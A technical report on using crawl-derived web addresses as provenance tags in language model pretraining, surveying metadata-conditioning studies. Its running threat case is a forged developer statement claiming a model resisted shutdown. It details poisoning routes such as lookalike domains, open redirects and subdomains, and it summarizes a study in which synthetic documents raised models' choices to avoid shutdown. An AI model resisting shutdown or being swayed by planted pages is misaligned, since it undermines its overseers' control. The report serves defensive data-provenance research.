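# Crawl-Derived Source Tags as Provenance in Language Model Pretraining

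## Where a source tag comes from and what it is meant to prove

A source tag is a label that names where a training document came from, usually a web address or a domain name. The software that prepares a language model's training data attaches the tag, using the crawler's record of the download and not the page's text. Because a page's author can write anything on the page but cannot write the tag, the tag might serve as evidence of origin where a signature or a letterhead would not.

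Source tags are used in pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model. A developer gathers a large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. Much of the text comes from the public web. A few companies run their own crawlers, which are programs that download pages in bulk. Many others start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has grown since 2007. In ordinary pretraining, the model receives a page's text without a label showing where it came from.

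### From server to training sequence

Common Crawl's crawler visits about three billion pages in each cycle, by the organization's own count, and ranks addresses by how close they are to the core of the web's link structure. Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide shows the record of one download, the Wikipedia article on Saturn. The crawler requested the article from en.wikipedia.org on 30 November 2024 and stored the reply in a WARC file, the standard archive format for web crawls.

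That crawl record has three layers, each with a different writer. The crawler wrote the top layer, which holds the address requested, the time, the IP address of the machine that answered, and a digest, a fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the stored content. Wikipedia's server wrote the middle layer, which holds a success code, the time on the server's clock, and the date the page last changed. The bottom layer is the page itself.

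People who build tags need to separate the fields the crawler recorded from those the server supplied, because both get called "metadata". For Wikipedia's Saturn page, the server's timestamp is more than three and a half hours earlier than the crawler's because the server sent a stored copy. The server also gave the copy's age as 13,160 seconds, which accounts for the gap to within a second. Wikipedia's server was accurate here, but a dishonest server could have sent any date. It could also have sent any page title or hidden HTML fields, such as one that names an author. Common Crawl's WAT files, which collect metadata for each record, list the title and hidden fields in a separate branch from the crawler's own fields.

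The next step is text extraction, which pulls readable text out of the HTML. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version that keeps the page's address in a header, followed by "Saturn - Wikipedia", "Jump to content" and a long run of menu labels. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built the 15-trillion-token corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets* from 96 snapshots. They found too much menu text in the ready-made files, so they used a dedicated tool to extract text from the raw HTML. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the work behind another widely used corpus, reports that either of two such tools raised its main benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the ready-made text. These tools probably also remove a site's masthead and menus, which offer some weak evidence of where the page came from.

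The next step is filtering, which relies partly on the address. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) rejects some pages by address alone, before any computationally intensive processing, and later deletes every web address that appears in the extracted text. Penedo and colleagues also dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, then removed repetitive and low-quality text. *FineWeb2* (2025) reuses the same steps, up to text extraction, for other languages. After filtering, deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. The FineWeb pipeline aims to group documents that are at least 75% similar and keeps one at random from each group.

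The address usually disappears at the last step, when a tool turns the text into tokens. In NVIDIA's *Pretraining Datasets*, a page of documentation for its training software, the source field reads "www.nvidia.com" in one sample record and "The Internet" in another. The tool converts the text field, and according to the page, the other fields are "not saved or used in training". In NVIDIA's *Data Preparation* guide for a related library, the sample records have only a text field, and the tool adds a token to mark where each document ends.

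So the pipeline discards web addresses it already has. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that these addresses are readily available in most pretraining corpora. To keep one, an engineer has to copy it from its own field to the front of the text before tokenizing it.

### A page that claims to be the developer's own

Suppose an AI developer publishes a statement on its own site about what its model refuses to do and whether it accepts being shut down. Somebody else puts up a page on another site with the same letterhead and the heading "Official statement", claiming that the model resisted shutdown whenever it could in the developer's internal tests. Under the pipeline above, both pages reach the model as strings of tokens, and the model can tell them apart only by their wording. If the forger copied the genuine statement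 and changed a few sentences, deduplication may even discard one of the two at random, possibly the genuine one.

The letterhead, heading, byline and corporate style are cues that an author writes, and they do affect models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote a paragraph explaining that no single solution exists. They then added three words that anybody can type, "ARC Technical Report:", in front of the title (ARC is a research organisation in the field), and the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. This is an anecdote, because they took one sample per prompt, from a model that had been trained further after pretraining.

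Such a cue is worth something only while forgers leave it alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{forged}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{forged})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{forged})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 pages presented as the developer's are genuine, and that all 10 have the letterhead. If only 2 of the 90 forgeries have it, then 10 of the 12 pages with the letterhead, or 83%, are genuine. Once forgers learn that models give weight to letterheads, all 90 forgeries will have one. The last fraction in the formula then falls to 1, and a page with the letterhead has only the original 10% chance of being genuine. Nothing discourages forgers from copying the letterhead, since doing so takes almost no effort.

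The pipeline records the address it requested and the time of the request, so a forger cannot get the developer's address into the crawl record just by typing it in the text. The forger must get that address to deliver the forged text, which can happen, for instance, after a domain changes hands or through a comment box.

### Whether such pages change a model

A forged statement matters much only if models learn from what they read about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents, and varied only the material about AI systems. They trained one model on the ordinary mix. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI and replaced the affected documents, 9.3% of the pretraining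 set. They trained two more on the ordinary mix plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, acting badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. For 2,671 of these, which came from articles and podcasts, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no synthetic document matched them. The figures give how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training:

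| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents, AI acts badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents, AI acts well | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, but some remained. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned options 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mix. Adding about 500 million synthetic tokens in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as spreading ten times that amount over the whole run (15.2% compared with 13.2% misaligned after post-training).

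These results show that pretraining text about AI systems can change a model's behaviour, but the harmful effect our forger wants was weak. Adding documents with bad examples increased harmful choices by six points on scenarios close to those documents and had no effect on the rest. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one, though inserting such documents late left a lasting increase in harmful choices. The added documents also came to about five billion tokens, far more than one forged page. The models are small by current standards, each condition had a single training run, and the models were tested only on choosing between two options, which is very different from acting.

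The study also leaves open whether a developer's name on a page adds to its effect, because the conditions differ in what the documents depict, not in who seems to have published them. It does show how easy author-written cues have become to produce. Tice and colleagues had language models write 14.9 million documents in the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and fiction. A forger could fill a site with press releases using a small fraction of those resources.

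### Four claims behind one tag

Put the developer's domain name in front of a statement and a reader may take it to support any of four claims:

1. **Fetch.** The crawler downloaded this text from this address.
2. **Control.** The address belonged to the developer at that time.
3. **Authorship.** The developer wrote the text.
4. **Truth.** What the text says about the model is true.

The crawl record directly supports only the fetch claim. It supports that claim rather well, because Common Crawl never rewrites an archive file and the digest exposes later tampering, but there are small gaps. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) now notes in an erratum that the crawler cuts files off at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025), so a record may hold only the start of what the server sent.

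No field in the crawl record names an owner. The IP address identifies a machine, which may belong to a hosting company, and one party can give up a domain name and another can then register it. Supporting a claim about who controlled the domain at the time of the download therefore requires evidence from outside the crawl, such as the domain's registration history for that date.

A source tag is even weaker evidence of authorship. The Saturn article was really fetched from an address the Wikimedia Foundation controls, but volunteers wrote the text. The tag en.wikipedia.org indicates the kind of text that follows (encyclopedic, edited by many people) but doesn't identify anyone who stands behind a particular sentence. Even a developer's site may host a forum where users write the text.

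Truth doesn't follow from the other three, because a developer can be mistaken about its own model or flatter it. In the running case, though, establishing authorship is useful even without establishing truth. If the developer said the model accepts shutdown, people can hold the developer to that statement. A forgery misrepresents what the developer said, even if its content is accurate.

### Earlier uses of addresses as labels

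Labels of this kind began as a way to steer what a model writes. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters at Salesforce with a "control code" in front of every training sequence. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a text $x$, one token at a time. CTRL learned the probability of the text given its code $c$:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c).$$

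Most codes named a domain of text, such as Wikipedia or Reviews. For one large collection of web pages, Keskar and colleagues also began each document with the URL used to download it. That URL is a source tag in this report's sense.

The model learned a good deal from those URLs. Given an invented CNN URL about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about Obama and Cameron when the URL contained the year 2014 and about Trump and May when it contained 2018. For September 2007, it imitated CNN's style convincingly, with a London dateline, but described George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair at 10 Downing Street, which Blair had left that June when he stepped down as prime minister.

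Keskar and colleagues also used the model to rank domains by how likely each made a given sentence. Reddit's science forum ranked among the top three sources for both "Global warming is a lie." and "Global warming is a real phenomenon.", and removing a full stop changed the ranking. They warned that source attribution "cannot be considered a measure of veracity".

Hubinger and colleagues came closer to treating the address as provenance. Their essay compares a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show, with the camera standing for the whole process that collects training data. To get the model to predict a real newspaper article, conditioning on its appearing at nytimes.com would work better than writing "New York Times" in the prompt, because a parody can contain those words too. They therefore suggested labeling all training text with its date and address, preferably at random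 points in each document, so that one could stop the model anywhere and see which source it predicts for the text.

As a condition of the scheme, developers should commit to keeping the labels in training as genuine as they can, and should make that commitment obvious to the model. Otherwise, the model may learn to expect mislabelled text. The scheme's proposers argued that false labels in a prompt do less harm, as long as none occur in training. They also conceded in a footnote that a label is only one more observation, which somebody could fake or get wrong.

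In both works, the label serves the person who writes the prompt. A developer who wants it to protect against forged statements must also consider people who write web pages and know that the labels exist. The commitment that Hubinger and colleagues asked for requires the pipeline to record addresses accurately. Even if it does, it will put the developer's name on a forged statement that the crawler found at the developer's address.

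## Adding source tags to training text, and what they do to the model

Gao and colleagues kept each document's web address, which other pipelines discard, because they hoped it would make pretraining more efficient. Their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), has two stages. In metadata conditioning, the model is trained to predict a document's text with a tag placed before it. The cooldown is a final stage of pretraining without tags, so that the model also works without them.

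### The training procedure

The pipeline first cuts each document's address down to the host name, the full name of the server. For Wikipedia's article on Saturn, that leaves en.wikipedia.org. It then writes the host name above the text, and the model receives something like this:

```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun and the second largest in the Solar System ...
```

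For the first 90% of the run, every document starts with such a line. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text. For one document, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid c,\,x_{<i}).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the document's tokens, $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before the $i$-th, $c$ is the tag line, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

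The tag appears only to the right of the bar, where the model can read it. The sum has no term for predicting the tag itself, an omission called loss masking. Gao and colleagues chose it because training on the tag tokens slightly lowered test scores in their early experiments. Masking has a drawback for provenance, though, because Hubinger and colleagues wanted the model to practise predicting the source, and a masked tag gives it no training in doing so.

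In the last 10% of the run, the formula no longer includes $c$, and the model trains on new, plain documents. Nothing is reset, so the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, continues its planned decline.

Engineers who copy the method also need to pack documents carefully. Training sequences have a fixed length (8,192 tokens in this case), so the software fits several documents into one. Gao and colleagues blocked attention between documents, which stops a token from drawing on a neighbouring document's text or tag. They also started every sequence with a new document, discarding some text to do so, because otherwise a sequence could open partway through a long document with no tag above it. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, instead split long documents and repeated the tag before each piece.

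### The gain in accuracy

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained two models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM corpus, one with MeCo and one in the standard way. They tested both, without tags, on ten question sets covering knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt. The standard model averaged 55.7% and the MeCo model 56.7%. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so by this measure MeCo needed a third less data.

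The one-point average gain is small and uneven across the ten test sets. The score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose by 5.2 points, which accounts for half of the average gain, while scores on three other sets fell. Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting. To estimate the noise, they took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data, getting averages of 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. Those three runs share their starting point and their first 144 billion tokens, so they show only the variation from the data used in the last 10% of training.

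MeCo also beat standard training at 600 million parameters (by 0.2 points), 3 billion (0.6) and 8 billion (0.6), and on two other web corpora (1.1 and 0.8). These repeated gains are better evidence than any single one, because six gains out of six would be unlikely if tags did nothing.

Without a cooldown on untagged text, a model trained with tags averaged 50.3% when tested without them, more than five points below the standard model. On one set of common-sense questions, its score fell from 64.8% to 37.2%. Leaving 10% of documents untagged throughout training raised the average to 56.4%, but saving the untagged documents for the end did slightly better. Lengthening the cooldown to 20% of training made almost no difference, and at 30% the average slipped to 56.2%.

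The cooldown leaves the model more exposed to the forged developer statement. A forged page that falls in the last 10% of training has no tag, and Tice and colleagues' late insertions suggest that text about AI has a strong effect at that stage. Gao and colleagues took their cooldown text from another part of the same web corpus. A developer who wants tags for provenance could use vetted text for the cooldown instead, though that text would be less varied.

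### Which part of the address does the work

Gao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other kinds of tag:

| Tag | Example | Ten-task average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Host name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Last part of the host name | org | 56.2 |
| Most common 2% of host names, others "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org | 56.3 |
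| Most common 0.2% of host names, others "unknown" | en.wikipedia.org | 56.4 |
| Host name replaced by a fixed random string | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

Surprisingly, the model scored just as well when random strings replaced the host names. Each host name always became the same string, so the model could still learn which documents belonged together, but it could not read anything in the name. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tag helps mainly by grouping documents, and they offer two guesses about how. The model may learn to favour groups that contain useful text, or it may merely organise what it learns more neatly, without learning which groups are good. Their results are consistent with both. The difference matters a lot for provenance, because only a model of the first kind would have learned anything like trust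 in a source.

The rows with "unknown", where rare host names are hidden, are relevant to small sites. The most common 2% of host names, with more than 100 documents each, cover about 65% of the corpus. Hiding the rare names seems to have lowered the score by 0.4 points, so they probably contribute something, although a difference that small could be noise. An AI developer's own site may well be among the rare ones. If the corpus contains thirty of its pages, the model has thirty examples from which to learn what the site's tag goes with, whereas about one document in every 400 comes from English Wikipedia.

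Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, split the address differently, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Their standard model averaged 46.7% on nine question sets. The full address raised this to 47.7%, the host name alone to 47.2%, and the path (the part after the host name) to 46.9%. The opening "https://" alone gave no gain, at 46.6%. The path therefore helped here, though it had not for Gao and colleagues. It often briefly summarizes the page, so a model can predict some of the text by copying words from the address.

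Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that much of the model's attention went to "https://", the one part of the URL that is the same on every secure page and did nothing for accuracy. An auditor who checks how much attention a tagged model gives the tag could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

Training with five new tokens in front of the text also gave 47.1%, nearly half of the gain from full addresses. These tokens were the same every time and carried no information about the page. The model apparently learned to use them anyway, since its attention to them differed between good and poor documents. This makes it still harder to treat a rise in test scores as evidence that a model has learned who publishes what.

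The source's name can matter when the right answer depends on the place. *MAPLE* (2026) studies pretraining on news text with geographic metadata and reports a modest but consistent benefit over supplying the metadata only when the model is used. The web address probably provided most of the useful information, because it can contain a country code and identify the outlet.

### Typing an address into the prompt

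A tag can also steer a finished model. Gao and colleagues made up a host name to suit each question set, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, and put it in front of the questions. They didn't search for names that worked well. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

The effect was larger without worked examples in the prompt. On common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an image board notorious for offensive posts.

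Gao and colleagues then sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and rated their toxicity with an automatic classifier. Starting each text with en.wikipedia.org made the output less toxic for both models, and more so for the MeCo model. The standard model had never received addresses as tags, so it must have learned the association from ordinary text that mentions Wikipedia.

These tests show that the model still responds to tags after the cooldown, and that a tag does not need to match a crawl record to have an effect. At the time of use, a tag is a line of text, so whoever writes the prompt can type one, including the address of a site that does not exist. Whether a page's author can get the same effect by typing such a line inside the page depends on the tag's format.

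Fan and colleagues pushed the steering further by exaggerating the tag's effect. A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. Write $s(x\mid c)$ for the score of token $x$ with the tag and $s(x\mid\varnothing)$ for its score without. Their method uses

$$s(x\mid\varnothing)+\gamma\,\bigl[s(x\mid c)-s(x\mid\varnothing)\bigr],$$

so $\gamma=0$ ignores the tag, $\gamma=1$ applies it normally, and larger values amplify it. In most tests they set $\gamma$ to 1.5 and had GPT-4o grade the continuations of 50 prompts per subject from 1 to 10. With Britannica's address on history prompts, the grade of the tag-trained model rose from 5.70 to 6.73. The standard model gained even more, from 4.88 to 6.45, though on health prompts with a medical news site's address it gained less than the tag-trained one. So part of this steering doesn't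 depend on training with tags.

In one of their samples, the model was asked to continue "Paris is known for" under the address of the medical news site Medical Xpress. It wrote about 150 years of medical excellence and credited the city with discovering insulin and the X-ray. Researchers in Toronto discovered insulin, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in Würzburg. The address changed the subject and tone, but the text was still wrong. Another model, given a topic label for fashion blogs and $\gamma=2$, wrote that Julius Caesar died because "of his taste in makeup".

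### Why short prompts can suffer

A model without tags has to work out from the wording what sort of text it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a simplified formula. If the training text comes from several sources $c$, say Wikipedia and Reddit, then

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\sum_{c}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)\;p(c\mid x_{<i}).$$

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, given the text so far. Whoever writes the text controls that estimate. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift it, even if they were written elsewhere. When the model receives the true source $c$ as an input, the prediction becomes $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$ and no longer depends on the estimate.

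This is the best theoretical reason to expect that tags could make a forgery less effective, but it describes an ideal predictor. A real model may still rely on the letterhead when the tag names a different source. And when someone uses the model without a tag, it must again guess the source from the text.

Training with tags can also make the guess worse, as Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed with artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from grammars with five levels of rules and two versions of the rules at each level, which makes 32 possible grammars. Five labels name the versions behind a given string. During training, half of the strings came with some of these labels and the other half with blanks in their place. For the test, the model received the opening symbols of a string,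 without labels, and had to finish it. The table gives the share of grammatically correct results:

| Labels shown in training | 5 opening symbols | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

When given five opening symbols, the models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely. When given 25 or more, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or a little better. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the labels from the models' internal activity. On the models trained with three or five labels, these classifiers did no better than chance after five symbols, but most of the gap had closed after 50 to 100.

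Labels made $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$ easier to learn but gave the models much less practice estimating $p(c\mid x_{<i})$. Blank labels in half of the training strings did not make up for that. Average loss on unlabelled strings was practically the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

Short prompts without tags appear to do much less harm in natural language than in the artificial languages, probably because a few words of English reveal more about their source than five symbols of an invented grammar. When Fan and colleagues tested their address-trained model without tags, it matched the standard model on prompts with no worked examples (46.9% against 46.7%) and beat it on prompts with five (47.8% against 46.7%). As in the artificial languages, the benefit appeared only with longer prompts.

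This still matters for the running case, in which someone asks a model whether it accepts being shut down. The question will be one line long, which gives little hint of whether the answer should come from a press release or a forum post.

### Where the studies disagree

The averages below come from two different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Tag | Untagged 10% | Standard | With tags |
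|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Host name | At the end | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | Host name | Throughout | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Full address | Throughout | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | MeCo repeated | At the end | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| *Beyond URLs* | Host name | Throughout | 46.7 | 47.2 |
| *Beyond URLs* | Full address | Throughout | 46.7 | 47.7 |

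The result in the fourth row conflicts most with MeCo's. Fan and colleagues followed MeCo's two-stage recipe and found no gain, although their own version, which mixed in untagged documents throughout, did improve on the standard model. They suggest that the different corpus, model and test software may be responsible. A classifier had picked the pages in their corpus for educational value, so the sources may differ less from one another, and a host name may therefore add less information. That is a guess, and nobody has run the two recipes side by side on both corpora with several runs each. Until someone does, it is safer to say that addresses tend to help a little than that they cut the data needed by a third.

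Studies also disagree about topic labels, and this disagreement is easier to explain. Fan and colleagues found that addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not, whereas Gao and colleagues had got nearly the full benefit from topics. The results seem to differ because Gao and colleagues' labels divided the corpus more finely. They let a model write any short phrase, while Fan and colleagues used 576 fixed combinations of topic and format. *Beyond URLs* tested the effect of finer labels directly. Whole-number quality scores gave 46.6%, and scores about ten times finer gave 47.3%. Fixed topic labels gave 46.7%, and free-form ones 47.3%. The figures for settings that beat the standard model are averages over three training runs, which makes them somewhat more reliable than the single-run results elsewhere. Addresses still did better, and adding a fine quality score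 to them brought no further gain by the end of training.

The tag's position also affects training efficiency. *Beyond URLs* also put tags after the document and kept them in the loss, so the model had to predict them from the text. This gives the model practice in naming sources, which it doesn't get when tags are masked from the loss. But an address at the end gave 46.8%, barely above the standard 46.7%, though free-form topics at the end reached 47.3%. A developer can use this method to train a model to report its guess at the source, but is unlikely to get the efficiency gain that comes from putting the address first.

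### What this means for a forged statement

The experiments so far measure how quickly a model learns or how well a typed tag steers it. None placed a false document under a trusted tag, or put a forged statement on one site and the genuine one on another and then asked the model which was genuine. A model could get the one-point gain in accuracy just from grouping documents by source and still repeat the forged claim whenever asked. Testing whether tags change how much weight a model gives a claim needs a separate experiment.

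Castillo and colleagues tested resistance to an adversary, but with a signal other than source tags. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives descriptions of the coming text through a separate encoder. The part of the model that generates text can read from this encoder but cannot write to it. Steering the model this way withstood hostile prompts that defeated ordinary prompting and direct changes to a model's internal activity, which is encouraging for keeping control signals separate from text. During training, however, software computes the descriptions from the document's own words, so a page's author still determines them. To convey provenance, the separate channel would have to carry information from the crawl record.

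### Tags in large models

The largest model in the controlled studies has 8 billion parameters and was trained on only 80 billion tokens. At least one much larger model has been trained with similar labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the StepFun team's technical report, describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. An appendix describes "meta tokens" placed before a document to give its content type, language, domain and source. The loss includes these tokens at first and masks them later, whereas MeCo masks them from the start. A "source" in such a scheme could be a web address or the name of a dataset, and only a web address would be a source tag in this report's sense. A dataset label such as "web crawl" would be the same on the developer's statement and on the forgery, so it would not distinguish them.

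## Choosing a tag that page authors cannot write

A web address can separate a developer's statement from a forgery, but a forger can choose parts of the address. Anyone can put the developer's name in a path, a subdomain or a page title, or open a page with a line that looks like a source tag. Which field the tag uses therefore matters for security, even where it hardly changes test scores.

### Who writes each field

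| Field | Where a pipeline finds it | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Registered domain | Address requested | The registrant, from names nobody else holds |
| Host name | Address requested | The domain's owner, who can put almost anything before the registered part |
| Path | Address requested | The site's owner, or users where the site lets them |
| Page title | HTML | The page's author |
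| Declared canonical address | HTML or server's reply | The page's author or the site's owner |
| Declared date | HTML or server's reply | The page's author or the site's owner |
| Fetch time | Crawler's own fields | The crawler |
| Server IP address | Crawler's own fields | The domain's owner picks the machine, and the crawler notes which one it contacted |

The declared canonical address is a hidden line that gives the preferred address for a page's content. It helps search engines choose among copies, but a forger can enter the developer's address there as easily as in the visible text.

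*The WARC Format 1.0* is the specification for the archive files from the IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and other web archives. It forbids archive software from copying the file type a server declares into the field for the identified type without checking the content, because such declarations "may often be unreliable". The same caution makes sense for titles and dates.

Common Crawl has had trouble with both. Until late 2024, its metadata files took a page's title from the last title element anywhere in the HTML, which could belong to an embedded graphic. Nagel (2019) reported in *November 2019 crawl archive now available* that the capture times for robots.txt files, where sites list what crawlers may fetch, had come from the server's date header and were occasionally wrong. These errors were accidental, but a hostile site could cause the same errors deliberately.

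The safer fields are also the easiest to get. Common Crawl's *URL Index* lists captures in a table with columns for host name, registered domain, path and fetch time, but not for title, canonical address, declared date or IP address. The table for one monthly crawl is about 300 GB, and querying all of it cost about $1.50 in 2025.

Fetch time gives a latest possible date for the text but doesn't help identify the writer. The IP address helps a little, but one hosting company's machine may serve thousands of unrelated sites. A pipeline that starts from already extracted text also lacks the IP address, because the WARC standard bars the IP field from records of converted text. In *WET files don't seem to contain target URL's data*, Josh (2021) posted the header of one such record, which has the page's address and capture date but no IP address.

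A browser checks a site's certificate, a cryptographic proof that the server is authorized to answer for that host name. The WARC standard doesn't specify a way to record certificates, so nobody can later repeat that check from a record's standard fields.

Anyone can also write a WARC file and put any address in it. Software can build a record from an existing archive while keeping the original page's address, so Kreymer's *WARC Standard Suggestions* proposes a separate field for where the record's text was retrieved. A developer who gets crawl files from a third party relies on that party's software and honesty as well as on the address field.

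### Redirects

A redirect is a server's reply that sends the visitor to a different address. Common Crawl's index has a column for the new address, but as Nagel explains, its value comes from a header that the redirecting server writes. A forger's server can put the developer's address in that header, so the tag should never come from this column.

The address on the record that holds the text is safer. Thompson (2017) asked how redirects enter the archive in *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*, and Nagel answered that each response record has the address of its own request and that following a redirect makes a new request. So if a forger's page redirects to the developer's site, the crawler gets the developer's text and files it under the developer's address. This describes the crawler in 2017, so anyone building tags today should test a few known redirects first.

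Other crawlers let the pipeline choose which address to use in the tag. Diffbot's *Do Extract APIs follow redirects?* explains that its service returns the final address in a separate field. Many websites have forwarding links, which count clicks or return people to a page after they log in. If the developer's site has one that accepts any destination, a forger can use it to publish a link that begins with the developer's address but leads to the forged statement. A pipeline that builds the tag from the address it first requested will then put the developer's name on the forger's text.

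Limiting the crawl to the developer's site doesn't prevent this. Diffbot applies the customer's address patterns only to the original link, so the forged page would pass. The pipeline needs to check the final address.

### One forgery, several possible tags

Suppose the developer owns northlab.example (".example" is reserved for illustrations and works here like ".com"). The forger owns forger.example and has free blogs on two hosting services. A full-address tag would be the entire address in the first column.

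| Address | Writer | Host name | Registered domain | Private domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www.northlab.example/shutdown | Developer | www.northlab.example | northlab.example | northlab.example |
| forum.northlab.example/t/88 | Forum user | forum.northlab.example | northlab.example | northlab.example |
| forger.example/northlab.example/shutdown | Forger | forger.example | forger.example | forger.example |
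| www.northlab.example.forger.example/shutdown | Forger | www.northlab.example.forger.example | forger.example | forger.example |
| northlab.blogspot.com/shutdown | Forger | northlab.blogspot.com | blogspot.com | northlab.blogspot.com |
| northlab.wordpress.com/shutdown | Forger | northlab.wordpress.com | wordpress.com | wordpress.com |

The full address is the weakest choice, because the forger gets "northlab" into all four forged tags. Using only the host name removes "northlab" from the first forged tag but not from the other three. In the fourth row, the forger's host name begins with the developer's complete host name. A program that compares whole strings would tell the two apart, but a language model might not, because it learns from tokens and the two tags share most of them.

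Using the registered domain as the tag removes the developer's name from all four. Software can't find the registered domain by keeping the last two parts of a host name, since that would give every site under co.uk the same tag. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, replying to Shukayev (2024) in *Definition of domain*, wrote that a registered domain is one that a person can buy from a registrar, and that Mozilla's Public Suffix List is the authority on where it begins. The *Public Suffix List* opens with official endings such as co.ae and gov.ae.

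The list also has a private part, for companies that give out names under their own domains. The *Data Dictionary* of the End of Term Web Archive, which uses a version of Common Crawl's index, gives blogspot.com and s3.amazonaws.com as examples. The index's private domain is the name one level below such an ending, so it distinguishes one blogspot.com author from another.

That separation matters if the developer publishes on a shared host. With registered domains, a genuine statement on one blogspot.com blog and a forged one on another would get the same tag. An engineer can cause this by accident, because tldextract, the Python library Common Crawl uses for this, ignores the private part of the list by default, according to its package description on Socket.

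The private part has gaps too. In the index file examined in Skeptric's *Read Common Crawl Parquet Metadata with Python*, "com" is the only private ending, even though the file contains WordPress blogs such as freefall852.wordpress.com, so all of those blogs have the private domain wordpress.com. Where a site separates its users by path, no domain column can distinguish them. For example, the address of Josh's Reddit page begins with www.reddit.com/r/dataisbeautiful, and its domain is the same as that of every other forum on Reddit.

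A coarser tag also merges pages that a developer may want to keep apart. In the second row, the registered domain gives a forum user's post the same tag as the official statement, while the host name separates them. But the registered domain pools the developer's pages. If thirty pages are spread over five host names, the model trains on an average of six examples of each host name but thirty of the registered domain.

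I suggest starting with the private domain, then adding host names by hand for the few sites whose official and user-written parts need separating. The effect of this choice on accuracy is uncertain because Gao and colleagues tested neither registered nor private domains, but the scores would probably fall between those for host names and those for bare endings such as "org".

A forger can still partly choose the tag when it is a registered domain. Nobody else can register northlab.example while the developer holds it, but northlab-official.example may be available. Registering that name costs money and leaves a record, unlike typing a line of text, but the model may still respond to the "northlab" in it.

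Reversing the order of the parts of a host name might help against deceptive subdomains. Common Crawl's index has a column that does this, turning www.example.com into com.example.www. In this notation, all the developer's host names begin with "example.northlab", while the fourth row becomes example.forger.example.northlab.www. Anything the forger adds comes after "example.forger". None of the metadata-conditioning studies above tested reversed tags for accuracy or security.

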